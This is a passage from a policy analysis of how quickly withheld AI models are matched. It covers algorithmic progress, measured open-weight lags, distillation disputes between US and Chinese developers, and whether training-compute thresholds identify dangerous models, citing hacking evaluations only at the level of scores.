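The lower figures rely more on older models and the first stage of training, while the higher ones reflect more of the recent models and whatever shortcuts their developers used. For a group that can use existing models to help train its own, a delay of 12 to 18 months is a reasonable planning assumption. A group without that help would probably need two years or more.

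### How access spreads while leaders improve

Pilz and colleagues describe two consequences of cheaper training: more developers can afford to train a model with a given level of performance (the access effect), and a developer who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model (the performance effect).

They illustrate both with three developers: a company that spends heavily to advance the frontier, a smaller company, and an individual. As training gets cheaper, the large company reaches a new capability first. Later the smaller company can afford it, and eventually so can the individual. By then the large company has developed something more capable.

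The two effects are the same size under the formula. If a is 6, the group with $5 million can match the $140 million model after 1.6 years. By then, the leader can spend another $140 million on a model that would have cost $3.9 billion at the start, so it still has 28 times as much effective compute as the follower. Leaders have also increased their spending, which rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, so their lead in compute has tended to grow.

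A large lead in compute doesn't always mean a large lead in usefulness. Computers have been able to read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and spending more on that task now achieves almost nothing. Once a leader gets close to the best possible performance on a task, followers catch up. The danger of misuse depends on whether a model is good enough to do the harm, and a better model elsewhere doesn't reduce that danger.

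But until others catch up, the leader can use its better model for defence, by finding software flaws and building tools to detect attacks. Pilz and colleagues want governments to use this time too, by requiring large developers to test for dangerous capabilities and share what they find.

Whether the time is long enough to prepare a defense depends on the danger. Nine months is enough to fix many software flaws but probably not to produce and distribute a vaccine, and even 2.4 years might be too short for that. Pilz and colleagues think that in some fields, such as biotechnology, a better model may not be enough to protect against a weaker one, and that governments may have to restrict the spread of dangerous capabilities directly.

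Some of the delay gained by withholding a model's weights may pass before the model is even announced. Other developers' methods keep improving while a company tests a new model in private, so a model announced six months after it was finished is already cheaper to match. A release limit doesn't slow that research. Barnett thinks governments that wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research too, which would be a much larger intervention than keeping weights private.

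### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that anyone with enough money can train the model. Several other things can stop them or speed them up.

Data may be the most important factor. Epoch AI's essay argues that most of the measured progress may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. Developers now filter their text heavily, generate some of it with other models, and pay specialists to write more. Surge AI, which sells such data, had revenue of over $1 billion last year. A small developer can use good public datasets, and Gundlach and colleagues cite one whose creators claim a tenfold gain in efficiency. But a small developer can't copy a private dataset, and paying experts to write examples won't get cheaper as computation does.

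Expertise also varies widely. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers get up to 61 times as much out of their compute as a typical small developer. Even within one company, the models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. The formula can allow for this. If a newcomer needs s times as much compute as the original developer would, the wait becomes

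ln(sC₀/B) / ln(ah).

A newcomer who is ten times less efficient would wait another 1.7 years if a is 3, or another six months if a is 60. The gap may be smaller for the most capable models, because Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of their performance to the amount of compute.

Secrecy makes this gap harder to close. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in detail in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think such knowledge now spreads mainly through employees changing companies, leaks, and independent discovery. Anyone who stole the weights would have the model without this delay.

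Money doesn't guarantee access to chips either. At $2 an hour per chip, $5 million rents 1,000 H100s for about 104 days, but the group has to find a supplier with 1,000 connected chips to spare. Export controls may rule this out in some countries. Large companies such as Google and Amazon design their own chips and probably pay less for computation than their customers do.

The rates may also change. Gundlach and colleagues expect algorithmic progress to slow if developers can't keep increasing their compute, because the most valuable methods need scale. But AI systems now do some of the research. In Tadepalli's simulations, this leads to a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of cases, although Tadepalli warns that the data can't support a precise probability. An acceleration would shorten every delay in the tables.

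### Measurements that would narrow the range

The most useful experiment would repeat the work of Gundlach and colleagues with much more compute. A laboratory could train models with 2023 and 2026 methods at several scales, up to perhaps 10^23 FLOP, and measure how much compute the newer methods save at each. This would show whether the savings still grow with scale. It would also separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, which is hard to do by comparing existing models because the two have improved together. Keeping the data fixed in some runs and the algorithms fixed in others would show how much of the gain an outsider could get without private data.

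Developers could help without running any experiments by disclosing more about how they trained their models. Researchers often have to guess how much compute a closed model took, and Scher had to leave out OpenAI's o1 for lack of a good estimate. Even less is public about the compute used in later stages of training, where much of the recent progress has happened. If developers published both figures and said whether they trained on another model's outputs, researchers could estimate separate rates for independent reproduction and for reproduction that relies on another model's outputs. Tests that developers haven't seen would show how much of the apparent progress comes from training for well-known benchmarks.

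DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model, was trained with about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. In December 2025, Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 some model would reach almost the same score with about 1.9 × 10^23, a twentieth as much. A critic of the method predicted 3 × 10^23, about a thirteenth. Both forecasts imply much faster progress than 3-fold a year, and anyone with reliable compute figures for this year's small models can now check them.

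## How soon withheld models have been matched

Developers with enough money have often matched a withheld model within four to seven months, without waiting for training to get cheaper. Comparable open weights have sometimes taken much longer to appear, because the developers who caught up first chose not to publish theirs. Falling training costs matter more to groups with little money, and GPT-2 has the longest record of how fast those costs fall.

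### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019. It feared that people would use the model to write fake news and spam, so at first it published only a version about a twelfth of the size. Two larger versions followed in May and August. OpenAI released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

By then anyone could download a comparable model. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, published OpenGPT-2 in August, six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2. OpenAI had kept its training text private, so they followed the description in its paper and collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They adapted the code of a similar model. WIRED reported that they used about $50,000 of computing, which Google provided free. OpenGPT-2 did about as well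 as GPT-2 on most of the tests they ran.

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, estimates that the original training run cost about $43,000. The two graduates had slightly more than that to spend, so the formula for the delay predicts no wait. They presumably spent the six months deciding to do it, collecting the text and getting the code to work.

In January 2026, Karpathy reported training a model to GPT-2's level, as measured by CORE, an average of 22 benchmarks. The training cost about $73 and took three hours on one server with eight H100 chips. If the cost fell from $50,000 to $73 in 6.4 years, it fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year. Karpathy calculates a factor of 2.5 a year, starting from OpenAI's own cost in February 2019.

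Both rates are slower than the slowest case in the formula's table, in which algorithms improve 3-fold a year and hardware 1.3-fold. In that case, matching GPT-2 would have cost about $8 by January 2026. If algorithms had improved 6-fold a year, it would have cost about nine cents. If hardware did improve 1.3-fold a year, algorithms must have improved about 2.1-fold a year to produce a 2.8-fold annual fall in cost, which matches Gundlach and colleagues' estimate. The match may be partly a coincidence, but it fits their finding that small training runs gain less from new methods.

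### GPT-3 and GPT-4

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 and later sold access to it, but never published the weights. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), written for the think tank Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier studied how similar models spread. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, about seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but kept it private and didn't announce it for another year.

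Open-weight models of GPT-3's size took much longer to appear. Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3, and only to researchers who applied for it. BLOOM, which anyone could download, came out two months later from a collaboration led by the company Hugging Face. Between the releases of GPT-3 and OPT-175B, Huawei in China, Naver in South Korea and AI21 Labs in Israel all announced models of about GPT-3's size but kept the largest ones private.

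A law against publishing such models couldn't have affected the first seven months, since DeepMind had no plan to publish. It could have stopped Meta and Hugging Face from publishing theirs. The delay before the public got weights equivalent to GPT-3's therefore depended much more on who was willing to publish than on how hard the model was to build.

Cottier concluded that limited access to compute had held other developers back most, followed by limited expertise in machine learning and engineering. A large company could afford the final training run. Meta used 992 of Nvidia's A100 chips, and at the speed it reported, the computation would have taken about 34 days and cost $1.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. BLOOM's developers relied on a French public grant of supercomputer time worth about €3 million, an amount few university groups could have paid themselves.

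OpenAI's paper described GPT-3's design, size and mixture of training data, but the expertise to train such a model was harder to find. A team had to keep about a thousand chips working together, and Meta reported that hardware failures forced it to restart its training run by hand at least 35 times in two months.

Meta did not save compute through better methods either. Epoch AI lists its OPT-175B model at 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, about 40% more than GPT-3. The formula assumes that followers wait until better methods bring a model within their budget, but Meta could have paid for this training run in 2020.

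GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and OpenAI disclosed little about it. Sixteen months later, Meta reported similar quality for Llama 3.1 405B. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 seven months before it came out, so Meta's report came nearly two years after that training ended.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the copying of reasoning models

The Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. Its technical report gives a training cost of $5.576 million, which many people took as the price of catching up with OpenAI. The figure is 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. About 96% of those hours went to the main training stage, and most of the rest went to training the model to handle longer texts.

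DeepSeek says that the $5.6 million figure for V3 excludes earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries, data and the cost of buying the chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that the servers DeepSeek shared with its parent, a hedge fund, had cost about $1.6 billion. The $5.6 million also excludes the cost of developing the DeepSeek R1 model whose outputs were used to train V3 to reason. The figure is a fair estimate of the cost of repeating the final run with DeepSeek's methods, data and staff, none of which a newcomer has.

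V3 did use little training compute, though. The formula C = 6ND, where N is the 37 billion parameters V3 uses per token and D is its 14.8 trillion training tokens, gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI lists the same amount, less than a sixth of its estimate for GPT-4. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, V3 scores 133 and the original GPT-4 scores 126. Matching GPT-4 with a sixth of the compute 21 months later would mean that the compute needed fell 2.8-fold a year. Since V3 is better than GPT-4, the true rate was probably higher.

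DeepSeek matched OpenAI even faster on reasoning models. OpenAI previewed o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek published the weights of a comparable model, R1, in January 2025. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training compute at 4 × 10^24 FLOP and gives a speculative figure ten times higher for o1. OpenAI showed customers only summaries of o1's reasoning, so DeepSeek couldn't simply collect the full reasoning and train on it. But OpenAI's announcement revealed that training a model by trial and error on problems could produce this kind of reasoning.

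Once one laboratory has succeeded, others know the goal is reachable and put more effort into it. Epoch AI compares this effect with the four-minute mile. It also cites AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, with little public information about how it worked. Rivals don't get this encouragement if a developer keeps even the model's existence secret.

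### Measuring the open-weight lag

The open-weight lag is the time between a capability appearing in a closed model and an open-weight model matching it. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months. This test is lenient, because an open model passes if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark scores. If the open model's central estimate has to be higher than the closed model's, the average gap grows to six months.

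Using the same index, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. Epoch AI warns that these figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which developers can't tune their models for. Closed developers also don't always release their best models, and the index can't include models that outsiders haven't tested.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures hacking ability separately. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported results for two Chinese open-weight models. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older.

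AISI also ran longer tests, in which a model had to attack a simulated company network on its own. The main one has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI gives these tests less weight because there are few of them, and combines them with the shorter tests to estimate a lag of four to seven months. Its estimate for open models from January to September 2025 was six to ten months.

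The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, used its own set of benchmarks and put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matched each open model with the first closed model that scored at least as high on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis. On that measure, GLM-5.2 trailed by 3.4 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds two results from autumn 2026, one for hacking and one for working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture.

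| Measured by | Open models tested | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | general index | 3 |
| AISI | January to September 2025 | hacking | 6 to 10 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | general index | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | its own set of benchmarks | about 8 |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | general index | 3.4 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 | hacking | 4 to 7 |
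| Epoch AI | best in September 2026 | furniture assembly | about 7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | hacking | 6 to 7 |

The table doesn't show a clear trend. AISI's estimate of the lag has shrunk and Epoch AI's has grown slightly, and different tests of the same model give lags that differ by several months. SemiAnalysis argues that the gap follows a cycle, in which a leading laboratory jumps ahead with each new kind of advance, such as reasoning, and others then work out how it did so and catch up. A limit imposed just after such a jump might therefore gain more time than the average lag.

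A government concerned about hacking should plan on public models matching a withheld model's hacking ability within roughly four to seven months. That ability is considerable. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at about $1,000 per attack.

These lags are also much shorter than the formula predicts from the models' training compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148 on Epoch AI's index, close to the 150 of GPT-5, which OpenAI released less than six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and, speculatively, that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25, about eleven times as much. Cutting the compute needed for the same performance elevenfold would take 2.2 years if algorithms improved 3-fold a year, and seven months even if they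 improved 60-fold a year.

Training methods probably didn't improve that fast. The estimate for GPT-5 may be too high, or Moonshot may already have been using its compute more efficiently than OpenAI in August 2025. Moonshot may also have trained its model on the outputs of stronger models.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot promised in its July 2026 launch post for Kimi K3 to release the model's weights by 27 July. Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that K3 had cut the gap between open and closed models to perhaps three to five months, from a disputed estimate of six to nine. He based this on early benchmark results, which ranked K3 second or third overall on two general indexes.

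According to its model card, K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. If Moonshot trained it on between 15.6 trillion tokens (as Meta did for Llama 3.1) and 36 trillion (as Alibaba did for Qwen3), the formula C = 6ND gives a training compute of 1.0 to 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That would cost $20 million to $46 million at $2.95 per chip-hour. The estimate leaves out the later trial-and-error training, which may have been large. Even if that training doubled the total, K3 would be well below the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, though probably above the European one of 10^25.

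Moonshot says that better methods made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, released almost exactly a year earlier. This gain is close to the lower estimates of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI lists K2 at 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, so Moonshot probably also used three to seven times as much compute for K3. More of the improvement therefore seems to have come from a bigger training run than from better methods. A follower with a growing budget can match a withheld model sooner than the formula predicts, because the formula holds the budget fixed.

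K3 is further behind in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 and 76% for the leading American models. It never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. In the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models, although K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

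UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary and don't convert them into a lag in months. The results show that a model can be close to the frontier on general benchmarks but well behind on a dangerous skill. The lag on general benchmarks may therefore be a poor estimate of how long a government has to prepare for a particular threat.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. A developer writes or generates many questions, sends them to the teacher, and fine-tunes the student on the answers. The student learns the teacher's way of working through problems as well as its conclusions. Originally, the student also learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to a model usually don't reveal these probabilities, which is why Epoch AI considers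 "distillation" an inaccurate word for training on answers alone.

Epoch AI notes that developers have distilled DeepSeek-R1 with only about 4 billion tokens of text. That much output from Claude Opus 4.5 would cost $100,000 at Anthropic's price of $25 per million tokens. Training a 32-billion-parameter student model on it takes 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, or about $1,600 of chip time.

The student already has to be a capable model. DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the largest of which had 32 billion parameters. Alibaba had trained that model on 18 trillion tokens, which would cost about $7 million today. Distillation saves much of the work of the later training stages but little of the first and largest stage. The next table gives the scores that Epoch AI collected for R1 and its students. AIME and MATH consist of mathematics problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science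 questions.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps most of the teacher's score on MATH but less than half on the other two tests. A developer who tested it only on MATH would greatly overestimate what it had learned. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. It also thinks a follower needs a good deal of its own trial-and-error training to get a model that reasons well in many situations.

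Distillation, unlike independent reproduction, requires the original model's outputs. It doesn't require the weights, so withholding them does nothing to prevent distillation if the developer sells access to anyone who opens an account. The developer can make distillation harder by limiting each customer's usage, blocking some kinds of question, hiding the model's reasoning and closing suspicious accounts. A model is largely protected only if the developer keeps it for its own use or shares it with a few trusted customers. Even then, someone could steal outputs, or the developer could publish them.

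Open weights make distillation even easier, because nobody can limit how often a developer queries a model running on its own machines. Distillation is also an ordinary practice among American companies. Fortune (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its model Inkling.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

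According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026 of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*).

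If each of the 29 million exchanges produced 3,000 tokens, Alibaba would have had 87 billion tokens. That is over twenty times the amount that was enough to distil R1, but less than 1% of the text a developer uses in the main stage of training. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens, and quotes Lambert's view that that much data could meaningfully improve a model's later training.

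Michael Kratsios, the White House adviser who accused Moonshot in July of copying Fable, also defended "legitimate" distillation as a way to make smaller models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). In September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling models (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

By then, several US agencies had issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of model distillation, and Anthropic later attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither disclosure measures how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

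In a statement on K3, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET). The two claims are compatible if Chinese companies distil only their own models or open ones. In September the ministry called the American advisory groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

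Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that independent researchers said there was no evidence that Moonshot had used distillation to build K3, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. Lambert thinks distillation contributed at most a little to K3.

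In July, Anthropic said that distillation could bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it. Anthropic has a commercial reason to emphasise the practice, but it is also one of the few organisations that can see the accounts used for it.

### Separating copying from independent reproduction

Judging by the measured lag, if a developer sells access to a model but keeps its weights private, and at least one capable rival is willing to publish, a comparable open model appears in roughly four to eight months. For estimating this delay, it doesn't matter whether the rival copied the model's outputs or worked alone.

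If followers depend heavily on distillation, keeping a model internal would gain much more time than withholding only its weights. If they mostly do their own research, it would gain little beyond the months of secrecy. The older cases favour the second view, at least for rich followers. DeepMind matched GPT-3, and two graduates matched GPT-2, by training from scratch in six or seven months. But in each case the original developer had published its methods, and these cases include only successful attempts.

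The short lag of recent models, only three to five months, also suggests that followers had done much of their work before they could see the models they matched. Epoch AI assumes that a training run takes about three months, so a developer that learned everything about a rival's model on the day of release would need at least that long, plus time to make the methods work. Followers could still have used the rival model's outputs in the last stage of training, or learned from the outputs of earlier models throughout.

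The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's weakness in hacking supports the distillation theory. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking questions, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples. The evidence for this is thin. Moonshot may have done less training on hacking, and AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their safeguards off. Open models also trail by about seven months in furniture assembly, which developers have no reason to block.

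Training records would be much better evidence. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of six models whose developers published the training data, code, logs and intermediate versions. The largest ranks first or second on most coding and agent benchmarks against four open-weight models of about the same date. The training data includes about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, so publishing the records doesn't by itself make the model an independent reproduction. But with such records, researchers could find out which models generated that text, retrain a smaller version without it, and measure how much ability was lost.

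Few companies will publish this much, but regulators could ask to inspect the records privately. Outsiders can also look for a teacher model's unusual mistakes in a student model's answers. This works best with mistakes that appear nowhere on the web, because a model can pick up a rival's phrases from web data alone. DeepSeek said in its 2025 paper on R1, for example, that V3's web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

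When a developer closes thousands of accounts or stops selling a model, researchers could also compare the progress of followers that lost access with that of similar companies that never had it. A sharp slowdown in the first group alone would suggest dependence on copying. The most informative comparison would measure how long a rival takes to match abilities in a model that nobody outside the company can query, except a government tester who records when the abilities appear. This would measure independent reproduction directly.

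## Whether training compute identifies dangerous models

A compute threshold for releasing model weights can block a harmless model because its developer used a lot of compute (a false alarm), or allow the release of a dangerous one because its developer used little (a miss). Raising the threshold leads to fewer false alarms but more misses, and lowering it does the opposite. Both kinds of error would decrease only if compute were more closely related to danger.

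A limit of 3 × 10^25 FLOP on open-weight releases would have blocked Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train and was about as good as GPT-4. It might well have allowed Kimi K3, another open-weight model, because K3's main training run took perhaps 1.0 to 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. K3 can attack a small, poorly defended company network on its own.

### How well compute predicts general ability

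According to scaling laws, a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as training compute grows. But regulators care about skills such as hacking, and scores on a single benchmark often rise unevenly. Combining many benchmarks gives a steadier measure. Ho, Denain and colleagues combined 38 benchmarks into one scale, on which capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. If training methods stay the same, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units on this scale, a little over twice the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

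A model's position on this scale also predicts its results on individual benchmarks fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the predictions explained 71% of the variation on average. There were exceptions, such as Anthropic's Claude models, which did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. A model's ability at a dangerous task could also differ from what its overall score predicts.

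Mertens and colleagues give the best measure of the scatter. For their 809 models they fitted

ln(y / (1 − y)) = 0.79 log₁₀(C) + date + developer + remainder,

where C is training compute and y is the score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, corrected for guessing. Ten times the compute would raise a score of 30% to about 49%. Across all the models, differences in compute explain 32% of the variation in scores. Date and developer explain about another fifth, and nearly half remains unexplained.

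By the formula, the 41-fold spread in efficiency among a single developer's models means that two of them trained with equal compute could score 65% and 35%. Compute therefore predicts quite reliably that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP will outperform one trained with 10^23, but it is very little help in judging which of two models just either side of a threshold is better.

Supporters of thresholds can point to a more favourable result for the best models. Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute 77% of the score of Llama 2 70B, the best model in their earliest period, and 88% of the score of GPT-4.5, the best in their latest. The second figure depends on a guess that GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, while Epoch AI lists 6.4 × 10^25, about sixty times less. With Epoch AI's number, the same formula gives compute about 60% of the improvement between the two models, rather than all of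 it. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the outside guesses about closed models and found that compute was still the main driver at the frontier, so its importance seems well supported even though its exact share is uncertain.

### Hooker's critique, two years on

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, a July 2024 paper by the computer scientist Sara Hooker, is the best-known criticism of using compute this way. It called existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". At the time, no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP over any other number.

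Much of the evidence concerned small models overtaking large ones. On a public ranking of open models, the best score by a model with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, a model from Abu Dhabi with over twenty times as many parameters. Parameter count is not a direct measure of training compute, but Falcon 180B also used about five times as much compute as Llama 3 8B. Its developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

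The pattern has continued. DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). A few months later, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reported a base model that performs about as well as V4-Pro's but uses only 8 or 16 billion, and credited this partly to better selection of training data. If DeepSeek trained both on the same number of tokens, the newer model took between a sixth and a third of the compute.

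Hooker also warned that thresholds don't count the compute used to run a model. That warning was probably the essay's best prediction, since OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, two months later.

Hooker's other points have held up less well. Hooker thought the next big gain in efficiency would probably need an entirely different architecture, but DeepSeek-V4 is still a Transformer, and much of the progress since 2024 has come from new training methods. Hooker also objected that no model in use had reached the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but xAI's Grok 3 passed it in February 2025. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030, so the threshold may soon flag many models that are not dangerous.

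Hooker's essay was partly right to doubt predictions of what models can do. General ability has risen fairly steadily with compute, as the combined scale shows, but the essay mainly doubted forecasts of particular skills. Coding skill has followed a predictable curve over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have improved erratically. Nobody has published a comparable curve for skill at making weapons.

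### More compute after training

A user can get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer or try again. If a model succeeds at a task with probability q on each attempt, and the user can recognise a success, then the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. UK AISI and CAISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, 22 attempts would take about 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of K3's training compute. AISI put the price of one such attempt at about $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so 22 attempts might cost between $1,000 and $1,900.

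In practice, a company might notice the first failed break-in and fix the vulnerability. The calculation applies better to work an attacker can do in private, such as searching a program for flaws.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a capability requires 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass, but only 10^24 if it samples many answers and reasons at length. Ansari adds that a modest model can become a powerful agent when someone connects it to tools and gives it a memory. The European, American and British thresholds that Ansari compared don't take any of this into account.

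### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Extra training after the main run can also make a model much more capable with little compute. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, defended thresholds by arguing that frontier language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. GPT-5 was probably an exception.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains how this could happen. Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute in the main run as in later training. Then they learned to train models to reason. Epoch AI roughly estimates, from limited data, that this let them reach the same performance with about a tenth of the compute in the main run. In its example, a developer who would have spent $200 million on the main run and $2 million on later training could now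 spend $20 million on the main run and the same $2 million on later training.

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Score on the 38-benchmark scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.60 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 2.09 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 2.65 |

The table's estimates put the last two models level, but they are imprecise, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 very likely took more compute. In a study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI separately estimated that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At the speed Meta got from its chips, that comes to between 1.2 and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

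If the hardware estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute is right and the estimate for GPT-5 is close, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, even though GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5 by more than GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4. OpenAI would have needed about 28 times as much compute to make the same improvement with GPT-4.5's methods, based on the average slope that Ho, Denain and colleagues measured. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have covered both models.

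The example is weaker evidence against thresholds than it looks, for two reasons. Part of GPT-5's lead comes from reasoning at length when it answers, which GPT-4.5 doesn't do. Epoch AI also expected the exception to be temporary. It cites an estimate that developers could increase later-stage training compute tenfold every four months. If later-stage training started at 1% of the main run's compute, it would match the main run after eight months, and any further improvement would again need much more compute in total. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to take more training compute than GPT-4.5.

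Training compute probably still matters, but ranking models by it can be unreliable for a year or so whenever developers find a way to improve them with less compute. This is a problem for regulators because new and untested abilities are likely to appear at those times.

### Specialised models

A specialised model can perform well with far less compute than a general model needs. The revoked American order therefore set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Hooker reports that xTrimoPGLM, a protein model, exceeded this threshold about sixfold, but its roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP is still far below the general thresholds. At current rental prices, that computation would cost only about $1.2 million, so a cost limit aimed at frontier models would not cover it either.

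Hooker found that models above the lower compute limit for biology didn't seem clearly riskier than earlier ones. A developer could also avoid that limit by keeping biological data below half of the training data. Galactica, a science model that Meta published in 2022, can work with biological sequences although most of its training data was about other things. Heim and Koessler would leave dangerous low-compute models partly to other regulation. This seems right, since no single compute threshold can suit both a protein model and a chatbot.

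### Hacking tests on open models

Tests from 2026 give a little direct evidence on whether training compute tracks a dangerous skill. On AISI's 70 short hacking tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one Claude model and GLM-5.2 matched a newer one. Eighteen of the tasks suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years of it, 19 suit someone with three to ten years, and eight require more. The models could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

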